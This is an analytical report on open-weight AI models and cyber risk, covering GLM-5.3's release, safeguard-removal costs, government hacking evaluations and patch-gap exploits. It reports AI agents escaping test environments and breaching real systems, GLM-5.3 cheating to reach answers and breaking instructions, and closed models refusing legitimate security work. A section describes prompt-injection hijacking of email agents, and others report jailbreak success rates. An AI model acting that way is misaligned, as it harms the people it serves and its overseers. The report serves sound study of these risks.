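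Even a model that resisted thousands of training steps might delay an attacker by only minutes and cost them tens of dollars. A model as large as GLM-5.3 would cost more to attack because it needs data-centre hardware, and the attacker might struggle to find suitable training material. Tamper resistance is therefore more likely to deter casual misuse than to stop a well-funded group.

### Separating risky abilities

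Filtering the training data keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model altogether, though vetted researchers might need it. Modular training instead puts that knowledge in a separate part of the model. During training, text labelled as risky changes only the weights set aside for that subject. The developer can delete those weights from the public version and keep the complete model for approved users.

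*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic's research fellowship programme, tested this on a model with about 250 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia with biology as the subject to remove. The model needed seven times as many training steps to relearn biology as a model that had been made to forget it after training by a standard method.

The method also worked better than filtering when some labels were wrong. If a filter misses a biology article, the whole model learns from it. In modular training, the part of the model set aside for biology may still absorb much of an unlabelled biology article, because it already handles that subject.

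GLM-5.2 is about 3,000 times larger than the model in that experiment, and Tse and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated modular training only at small scale. Hacking may also be much harder to separate from programming than biology is from the rest of Wikipedia. As with filtering, users could supply the missing information in a prompt.

### Testing a modified model before release

Ordinary safety tests measure the version of a model that its developer published, but a criminal might run a modified one. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers only the model with its trained safeguards in place, so CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

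In a worst-case test, the developer modifies the model on its own computers and measures what it can do without safeguards. OpenAI did this for biology and hacking before it released gpt-oss. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with and without their safeguards, at sizes from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The difference in dangerous capabilities grew with model size. A small model can't help a criminal much even without safeguards, so testing one reveals little about larger models in the same family.

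Developers can't try every possible modification before release, and someone may discover a more effective one afterwards. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the AI researcher David Krueger's warning to Canadian legislators that tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Zhang wants developers to specify the skills, money and time of the attacker they have in mind. If a tester with a small budget fails to make a model dangerous, a government might still succeed.

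### Deciding whether to release

Tse and colleagues' framework, published in November 2026, sorts models into three zones:

| Zone | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if someone modifies the model | Release the weights |
| Yellow | Tolerable with safeguards | Release in stages or restrict access |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone the release |

They recommend a stricter limit for open weights than for closed models, because the developer can't add controls later. The developer should consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it could do after modification and how well society could cope. The same model might become safe enough to release later, once defenders have had time to prepare. Developers should also compare the model with those already available. A model that exceeds the best closed models needs the most intensive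 testing and an outside audit, while one well behind them needs only light checks.

The framework lists what developers should consider, but leaves them to weigh these factors through "a holistic judgment". Two companies could put the same model in different zones, and each would be judging a product it wanted to release. The framework is still an advance for Z.ai, which published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

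### The delayed release of GLM-5.3

In a staged release, the developer gives a few people access first and gradually adds more, so that the developer can fix problems or cancel the release before the weights are public. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The weights were released on 25 August, three days earlier than expected, according to *GLM-5.3*, an article from the Italian company Noze.

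During the delay, selected security partners tested the model in controlled environments. Z.ai then widened access, including through the API, and published the weights once it had completed its safety evaluations, according to the framework it co-wrote. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, describe safeguards that involved screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks.

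Z.ai published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. It offered to scan other projects' code for bugs. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that Z.ai seemed to be the first Chinese developer to publicly delay releasing weights for safety reasons.

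The delay gave defenders some time to find flaws before attackers could download the model, and partners might have discovered a reason not to release it. But two weeks is very short for repairing software. Z.ai's list averages nine vulnerabilities per project, and maintainers have to check each report and write a fix, which users then have to install. The screening and monitoring on Z.ai's service also did not cover downloaded copies of the model. Z.ai acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people used or modified the weights.

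Z.ai's restrictions were temporary, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have more lasting ones that require organisations to register before using the companies' most capable models for hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic initially gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

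A month after GLM-5.3's release, Anthropic researchers tested its remaining safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked on Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the tests, so the comparison needs independent confirmation. Still, it suggests that the model remained easy to misuse after whatever Z.ai did during the delay.

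Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports the model's scores on hacking benchmarks but no results for its safeguards. It also says that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" during post-training, although Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities. Hugging Face has since recorded about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 in one month, so Z.ai could no longer withdraw the model if a serious problem were found.

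Developers could also use technical methods to give users more access than an API but less than a full download. In split deployment, part of the model runs on the user's computer and the rest stays on the developer's server. The two parts must exchange data for every token, which slows the model, and an attacker might be able to reconstruct the part on the server. Another method encrypts the model so that users need the developer's help to run it. Casper and colleagues say that existing versions work only on models with tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than even a small language model now has.

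### Weaknesses of closed developers' controls

Closed models are safer than open ones only to the extent that their controls work. The Next Web reported that FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many subjects) for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The developers can respond to a jailbreak by changing the model or its filters, but only once they know about it.

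Identity checks and bans are imperfect too. A criminal could hide behind resellers, as the alleged distillers of Claude did. Anthropic identified their accounts only after they had made millions of requests.

Someone might also steal a closed model's weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report, identifies 38 ways to attack the systems that protect them. The first LLaMA's weights leaked despite restricted access. Theft could be worse than open release in one respect, because a thief who kept the weights secret would have a powerful model that most defenders lacked. Publishing the weights removes that risk.

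Strict controls can also hinder legitimate security work. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models because, Axios reports, safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests. The non-profit SaferAI could not finish its hacking benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so often, while GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks.

Analysing malware and developing it can require similar technical steps, so a filter often can't distinguish defenders from attackers. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused on 10 tasks that asked it to develop working exploits without stating one. Blocking all such tasks would stop more attackers but also more defenders.

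Closed developers can reduce this problem by giving verified security teams fewer restrictions. This works best for organisations that are well known and have registered in advance. A volunteer who maintains a small piece of open-source software may lack the credentials, as well as the time to get verified when an attack begins.

### What the organisation running the model takes on

An organisation that runs a downloaded model gains privacy and a version nobody else can change, but has to do work that the developer of a closed model would otherwise do. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists access controls, logging, monitoring, policy enforcement and red-team testing (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

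Patching becomes the organisation's job as well. If the developer fixes a fault, a hospital that runs the model, for example, has to learn of the new version, download it, and check that it still works with the hospital's records and software. The hospital can delay the update, but its copy will have the fault until then.

A model may also contain behaviour that someone deliberately hid. The risk increases as more people modify and redistribute the model. Outsiders can upload their own versions to Hugging Face, so the name on a file does not guarantee what is in it. If the developer publishes a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, the hospital can check that its copy is identical to the original. This check does not work for a version someone else has quantized, and it can't show that the original was safe.

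#### Agent hijacking

Protection matters most when a model works as an agent that can take actions, such as sending email. An attacker might send a message containing hidden instructions to forward confidential files. If the agent follows them, the attacker has hijacked it without having access to the organisation's computers.

CAISI tested this in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar events and documents. It gave attackers four possible goals and hid their instructions in each of the three kinds of material. For each combination, CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on a practice set, then used the most effective one in the actual test. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

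CAISI then used an automated system that kept developing new attacks against each model. It ran the system five times, with one attack goal and one place to hide the attack. GLM-5.2 resisted the attacks for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. The closed models had their developers' additional safeguards switched on, while CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. The comparison therefore reflects what customers would get from each, not just differences between the models.

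The results are encouraging for organisations that run GLM-5.2, but giving the model unrestricted access is still unsafe. An attacker with the same weights can practise for as long as they like without anyone noticing. The organisation can limit the damage from a successful attack by letting the agent read only the files it needs and by requiring a person to approve payments or messages to outsiders.

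Monitoring is also necessary when there is no attacker. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that, in tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 cheated to get correct answers and violated instructions. An operator who checks only the final answer would miss this, so the logs need to cover what the model did along the way.

Free tools can replace some of the lost controls. Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules written in ordinary language, and Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia offer similar models. A criminal would leave them out, but they can protect an honest operator from accidents and unsophisticated attacks. Someone still has to write the rules and respond to the warnings. An organisation with no security staff may do better to pay a hosting company to run the model, although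 it would have to trust that company with its data.

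## Do open-weight models make cyberattacks more dangerous?

Criminals broke into computers long before anyone released a language model, so an attack that involves an open-weight model might have happened anyway. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools and models. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues proposed a method for assessing it, with six steps:

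1. Threat: name the misuse, how someone would carry it out and what resources they have. A lone hacker and an intelligence agency work very differently.
2. Existing risk: establish how much of this misuse happens without open-weight models.
3. Existing defences: describe how people already protect themselves, through technology or law.
4. Evidence of added risk: compare the release with a baseline, such as existing tools or a closed model.
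5. Ease of defence: consider how defenders could respond, including by using the same models.
6. Uncertainty: state the assumptions behind the conclusion.

The choice of baseline can change the answer. Suppose criminals would manage 100 break-ins a year with existing tools, 112 if a new model were available only through an API, and 130 if its weights were public. The release adds 30 break-ins compared with existing tools but 18 compared with the API. If defenders then used the weights to prevent 40 break-ins, there would be fewer than before the model existed. (These numbers are invented.)

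Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the method and found six incomplete. They also applied the method themselves, and judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models had made such images much easier for non-experts to produce and had already harmed victims.

The conclusion about software flaws applied to much weaker models. At the time, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used an open model to exploit such flaws. It is less clear whether the conclusion holds for GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published in August 2026.

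### From a flaw to an attack

GLM-5.3 could help a hacker at several stages, and a model that is good at one may be poor at the next:

- Finding a vulnerability, which is a mistake in software that someone could abuse.
- Building an exploit, which is a program that uses the vulnerability to do something forbidden, such as reading a private file.
- Completing an attack, which means getting the exploit to a victim, moving through their network to something valuable, and stealing or damaging it before anyone intervenes.

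Many vulnerabilities never lead to a useful exploit. A mistake may only crash a program, or another layer of protection may contain the damage. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) divides the middle stage, exploit development, into two steps. A hacker first turns a vulnerability into a "primitive", which gives limited control over the program, and then combines primitives into a complete exploit chain. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, could do both, and this worried its developers more than its ability to find vulnerabilities.

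An AI model helps an attacker most when it improves a stage of the attack that usually fails. Suppose a hacker has a 90% chance of finding a vulnerability, a 30% chance of building an exploit for it and a 10% chance of completing the attack after that, which gives an overall chance of 2.7%. A model that always found a vulnerability would raise the overall chance only to 3%. A model that instead raised the chance of building an exploit to 90% would triple the overall chance to 8.1%, though more than nine in ten attempts would still fail.

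In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe doubts that any single stage holds criminals back. Cybercrime relies on specialists who sell access to networks, move money and trade in tools. Saxe expects AI to help with many of these jobs at once, for example by letting one person supervise a team of hacking agents. If Saxe is right, a test that covers only exploits could miss much of the risk.

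### What attackers and defenders already had

Attackers could already automate some of their work before GLM-5.3. Fuzzing tools have long found vulnerabilities by feeding programs unexpected inputs until something breaks, and attackers can also use Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing security. Attackers have an advantage because they need only one vulnerability that works, while defenders must deal with all of them. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted that, even without a model like Mythos, researchers could already find many of the bugs it was finding. Aisle, a company that sells AI security tools, claimed that its system beat Mythos in several tests.

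Closed models belong in the baseline too. Saxe points to Anthropic's reports of hackers who used Claude to run parts of their attacks, including what the company called the first espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. People could also already download GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so GLM-5.3's marginal risk is smaller than it would be if there were no other open-weight models.

Defenders usually protect a system in layers, so that one failure doesn't expose everything. They scan their own software for vulnerabilities, and many companies pay outsiders "bug bounties" for reporting them. Developers of closed models also monitor their customers, but Kapoor and colleagues doubted that monitoring would reliably catch people searching for vulnerabilities to exploit, since looking for vulnerabilities is a normal part of security work.

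### Government tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test.

One test had 70 narrow tasks in areas such as cryptography, web security and reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates). Eighteen tasks were suited to someone with a technical background but little experience of security, 25 to an apprentice, 19 to a practitioner and eight to an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both released four months before it. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

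The other was an attack on The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A model has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. It finished about level with Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking.

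AISI concluded that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. CAISI, its American counterpart, also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6, putting it four months behind. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has fewer networks than narrow tasks to test models on. A model with the hacking skill for the next step might also stall because it plans badly over a long job.

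The open-weight models were also cheaper, going by the prices their developers advertised at the time:

| What AISI compared | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Per task, where both models always succeeded | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| Per task, where both models always succeeded | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |
| One full-length run on the network | Opus 4.6: $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 |
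| One full-length run on the network | Opus 4.5: $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |

DeepSeek has since raised its prices for output tokens by up to 4.6 times. Even if the whole cost had risen by that much, V4-Pro would cost $1.29 per task, about a tenth of what Opus 4.5 cost. A low price matters most to criminals who attack many targets and expect most attempts to fail. In June, security researchers were already worried that GLM-5.2 would make attacks easier to automate and personalise, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

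Kimi K3 was the next model to lead the open-weight field. The British and American institutes tested it together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before its weights came out. They used the same simulated network, along with ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far it gets towards a complete exploit. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program.

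| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the network | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Runs that completed the network | 1 of 10 | Up to 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3 still did better than GLM-5.2, which reached step 11 on average. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The benchmark gives credit for lower levels, so a model's score can rise by a third without the model building any exploits of the most serious kind.

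The one completed run is more worrying than the average suggests, because a hacker with a private copy can keep trying. If each try has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 65% after ten tries and 90% after 22. The 10% rate is only a rough estimate, since it comes from a single success. The simulated network also had no defenders watching it, no penalty for setting off alarms and a path that its designers had deliberately left open. On a real network, the first few failures might alert someone. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

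The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do, to measure the most those models could do. Kimi K3's safeguards were on, but it still attempted all of the work. The gap between what a criminal could get from the American models and from Kimi K3 was therefore smaller than it appears in the table.

### How good is GLM-5.3 at hacking?

Z.ai's own tests compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. Baptista and Chen reported these results:

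| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding and confirming vulnerabilities) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 was as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but much worse at exploiting them. Extra time did not help it catch up. In the last four hours, it completed 25 more tasks, while Mythos 5 completed another 66.

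Outside tests support the claim that GLM-5.3 was a large improvement. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench, almost exactly what the British and American institutes measured, which is some reason to trust its figure for GLM-5.3. Japan's AI Safety Institute found in an evaluation published on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Fasano and colleagues, of Anthropic, quote a 17 September assessment by CAISI that found GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for this work.

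Anthropic's report of 29 September compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview and found them almost level. GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%), according to *GLM-5.3*, an article on the blog of the web-hosting company Donweb. If the attempts were independent, a difference this small could easily be due to chance. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, 140 days before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights.

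Anthropic's and Z.ai's results are consistent because they used different Claude models for comparison. By late August, people could download an open-weight model roughly as good at building exploits as the best closed model of April, but by then Anthropic had a clearly better model.

Epoch AI combines several hacking tests into one index. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found in October that GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. That puts it level with the best closed models of March or April, which fits Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview. The lag was longer than the four months AISI had found for GLM-5.2 on narrow tasks, even though GLM-5.3 is a much better model. The tests differ, but closed models had also made one of their largest jumps in hacking ability in April, so open-weight developers had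 more to catch up on.

Longer attacks were still difficult for GLM-5.3. In tests by the security company Irregular, it completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. A single success is weak evidence of reliability, but it is a reasonable standard for judging the threat from an attacker who can keep trying.

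All these tests measure what the model can do, which is only part of marginal risk. Tse and colleagues complained in November that most evaluations still don't systematically compare open-weight models with the tools and models people already have. A good test would give the same tasks to people of similar skill, some with ordinary hacking tools, some with an older open-weight model and some with GLM-5.3.

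### Attacks on software before users get the fix

Epoch AI's other October study comes closest to showing what GLM-5.3 adds. When Mozilla fixes a vulnerability in Firefox, the fix appears in the browser's public code before users receive the update. Anyone who reads the code during this "patch gap" can work out the vulnerability and attack people who still have the old version. This used to take a lot of time and expertise, or special access to a leading closed model.

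*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test of GLM-5.3 on this job. The test was meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. The model had up to 48 hours to attack each of the six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public when that version came out. It succeeded against all six, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Each time, it produced a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything.

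Each successful exploit cost about $1,000 in computing. The whole Firefox project, including early experiments and building a realistic test environment, cost more than $100,000, or more than $16,000 for each of six versions. A real attacker could skip some of this preparation but would probably pay for failed attempts, so $1,000 is a low estimate for a beginner and a fair one for someone repeating a method that works.

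To attack the most recent versions of Firefox, GLM-5.3 had to combine the published fixes with a second vulnerability, not yet public, that got it past the browser's other protections. Epoch AI reported this vulnerability to Mozilla, which fixed it in the release of 27 October, so later attacks of this kind should be harder. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed, though Epoch AI spent about $100,000 on them too. Ament and colleagues don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a better model might succeed.

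None of the services that ran GLM-5.3 for the experiments, including Z.ai's own, blocked the work. This supports Kapoor and colleagues' doubts about monitoring. It also means the attack didn't depend on a private copy of the weights, at least while hosts were no stricter than this. A private copy would matter more if hosts improved their checks, because it would still work.

Mozilla can do a lot to narrow the patch gap. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers release security fixes faster and keep them private until they can be deployed. They also advise against publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but an attacker who builds an exploit in two days could still have five days to use it.

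A working exploit is only one step in an attack. The hacker must also get people to visit the page before they update their browsers, and then profit from the files. No real user lost data in these experiments.

### Would an open Mythos have been "fine"?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got a model like it. Anthropic said the effects on economies, public safety and national security could be severe. Lambert objected at the time in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, but conceded that the case was less simple than earlier alarms because the risk to computer systems was more real than the risks people had imagined from GPT-4.

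In early October he went further, arguing that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview and that its weights had been public for over a month with little sign that much had changed. He thought the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. He expected that such a leak would have led to more security incidents and said it would be bad for society, but thought it would speed up an existing trend rather than create a new kind of danger. He added that people who feared open weights had made a prediction that events could prove wrong.

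A wave of disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". Researchers announced critical vulnerabilities, including one known as PHP2Shell, in GitLab and other widely used software. Reports of hacks increased, and the companies that respond to security emergencies were under strain. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance stopped withdrawals because it suspected that hackers had stolen billions of dollars.

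In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revised part of his claim about those risks on 30 October. He largely stood by it but was "nervous about it", and noted that he is not a security expert. He no longer thought "fine" was the right word for what was coming, and instead described an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software. He said the chaos had so far mostly affected people who run large digital products. He gave more credit to those who had calmly predicted a period of instability, but still thought some warnings had been exaggerated.

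Lambert is right that the first month counts against the most extreme predictions. If access to a model like Mythos were enough to cripple public infrastructure, some sign should have appeared. But a month is a short time for an attack to be planned, carried out and discovered.

A larger weakness in his argument about April is that trusted defenders had already spent more than four months finding vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview when GLM-5.3 came out. If criminals had had Mythos Preview from the first day, they could have exploited many of those vulnerabilities before they were fixed. A quiet September is therefore weak evidence about what would have happened in April, and it might even show that restricting Mythos Preview worked.

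Others think open weights have already raised the danger. Fasano and colleagues, whose company sells closed models, say that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious hackers can do, though they accept that defenders benefit too. Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, which also sells closed models, warned in August about open-weight models with hacking skills close to those of the leading models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Saxe argues that GLM-5.2, though weaker than Mythos, was already a greater emergency because criminals could run it privately.

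### Which incidents involved open-weight models?

A disclosure is a report of a vulnerability, often from someone who wants it fixed. A sharp rise in disclosures may mean that defenders, attackers or both are finding more vulnerabilities. Lambert describes critical vulnerabilities turning up much more often while companies work on repairs, but does not trace October's disclosures to particular models.

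Sorting the known cases by the kind of model involved gives a mixed picture:

| Case | Model | Real victims? |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking and espionage campaigns that Anthropic documented | Closed (Claude) | Yes |
| Breach of Hugging Face during a test | Closed (OpenAI) | Yes, though unintended |
| Other systems hacked by agents that escaped Anthropic's tests | Closed (Claude) | Yes, though unintended |
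| Escape from a test environment | Open-weight (Kimi K3) | Unclear |
| Epoch AI's Firefox exploits | Open-weight (GLM-5.3) | No |
| October's vulnerability disclosures | Not traced to either | Unclear |
| Suspected theft from Binance | Not traced to either | Yes |

*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a Wired article reposted by ChinaTechNews, reports the escapes. They were containment failures during tests, so keeping the weights private didn't prevent them. Cryptocurrency companies suffered large thefts long before these models existed, so there is no reason to assume AI played a part at Binance.

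By 6 October nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, according to Donweb's account of Lambert's argument. The table can't show whether closed models are more dangerous than open-weight ones, because misuse of closed models is easier to detect. Anthropic could report the misuse of Claude because the hackers' requests passed through its computers. If someone runs GLM-5.3 on their own machine, no company has a log to examine, and the victim may find only the exploit. Investigators can't usually tell from a piece of code whether a model wrote it, let alone which one, so attacks involving open-weight models could be rare, or common and unrecognised.

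### The breach at Hugging Face

The best-documented use of an open-weight model in a real emergency was by a defender. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When closed models' safeguards blocked Hugging Face's investigation of the breach, the company turned to the open-weight model GLM-5.2.

*When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter from DeepLearning.AI, presents this as the opposite of what some developers of closed models describe. A closed model caused the attack without anyone intending it, and defenders got help from an open model after other closed models proved no help. The case does show that safeguards can keep a model from helping defenders when they most need it.

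Hugging Face's experience is weaker evidence about the overall balance between attackers and defenders. Hugging Face has AI engineers and access to the hardware that GLM-5.2 needs, while a hospital or a town council probably has neither. It also managed with GLM-5.2, which by Z.ai's figures is less than half as good as GLM-5.3 at building exploits, so defenders may be able to do much of this work with a model that is less useful to attackers.

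### Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

Defenders have some advantages when both sides have the same model. Kapoor and colleagues point out that defenders have better access to their own systems, including the signals those systems produce as they run, and can use AI to monitor these signals faster than people could. Defenders can also search software for vulnerabilities before releasing it, and a single repair can protect every user. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that Z.ai listed 1,097 vulnerabilities of medium to high severity before it released GLM-5.3's weights. Some of the vulnerabilities Z.ai listed were about 40 years old, and attackers could have found any of them first.

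However, fixing vulnerabilities takes longer than finding them. Suppose a new model finds 100 vulnerabilities in a volunteer team's software, and the team can fix 20 a week, so the repairs take five weeks. If attackers get the model on the same day as the team, they can exploit the unfixed vulnerabilities during those weeks. If they get it five weeks later, they find nothing to exploit, as long as users have installed the updates. Easier searching helps both sides, but only defenders have to make repairs, and each published repair opens a new patch gap.

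AISI calls the lag between closed and open-weight models "preparation time" because defenders with access to the best closed models can use it to fix the vulnerabilities those models find. A shorter lag gives defenders less time to do this, even if open-weight models later help them.

Tom Uren, writing for Lawfare, thinks governments should put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into preparing for everyone to have a model as good as Mythos 5 on their desk. He calls the attempt to keep such models from criminals "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to strengthen their own systems and those of private companies. He is probably right that the models will spread, given how quickly GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos Preview. But strengthening systems takes time, so even a temporary delay can be worth having, as in the example of the volunteer team, where five weeks decided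 the outcome.

Lambert thinks open models help keep attackers and defenders in balance. That argument is strongest for people whom closed developers might not approve, such as volunteer maintainers, who can scan their own code with GLM-5.3 without asking anyone. But to benefit, the volunteers need someone to give them the time and computing power to use it.

### Do the assumptions of 2024 still hold?

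Kapoor and colleagues based their low estimate on the assumptions that defenders would keep better tools than attackers, that defenders would invest in using them, and that the balance between the two would not change dramatically as models improved.

Well-connected defenders still have better tools than open-weight models. Vetted organisations can use Mythos 5, which is far ahead of GLM-5.3 at building exploits. Axios reported that in June OpenAI also made its specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more capable and more permissive. For defenders without such access, the best available tool may be an open-weight model that criminals can download too.

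The strain on emergency responders in October suggests that defenders are investing, though perhaps not fast enough. On the third assumption, closed models improved suddenly in April, and an open-weight model had roughly matched that improvement by the end of August. It is unknown whether this favours attackers overall, and Epoch AI explicitly makes no claim either way.

The evidence so far suggests that GLM-5.3 poses more marginal risk than the low level Kapoor and colleagues found for open models in 2024. The model makes some exploits cheap enough for people who could not have built them before and whom Anthropic would not have approved to use Mythos. Test results are consistent on this increase in capability, but nobody has measured the resulting increase in harm. As of the end of October, investigators had not publicly tied any major attack to the model.

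GLM-5.3 may already have lost its lead to Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November. Ament and colleagues noted early figures suggesting that Kimi K3.1 Pro might be better at this kind of work. An assessment of the next release will have to include both models in its baseline. Judging releases one at a time in this way can miss how small increases in risk accumulate. If each new model made attacks 10% more likely to succeed than the last, every developer could fairly say that its own release added little, but after ten releases attacks would be about 2.6 times as likely to succeed.

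## Is the risk different for biological weapons?

Some people would accept an open-weight model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3, but not one equally good at helping to make a biological weapon. Their main reason is that defences against biological weapons take longer to put in place. Mozilla can fix a flaw in Firefox and send users the update within days. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, days after scientists published the virus's genome, but US regulators did not authorise it until December. Most of that time went on testing and manufacturing, which AI can't speed up as easily as design.

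Dario Amodei made this argument in a July 2026 statement, published by Anthropic, denying that he wanted to ban open-weight models. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defence would be "a multi-year operational task in the best case". His example was Operation Warp Speed, the US government programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. Responding to the letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and others in support of open weights, he disagreed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His company sells closed models, but he presented the attackers' advantage as a worry rather than a finding, and said that testing before release should settle the question.

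Others accept that vaccines are slow but doubt that a model would enable an attacker to make a biological weapon. Making one takes laboratory skill, materials and equipment as well as instructions, and much of the information is already in textbooks and scientific papers. Some defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, work whatever model the attacker uses. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that quite a few scientists think existing measures are enough.

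### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing power, but without the means to build such a model from scratch (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

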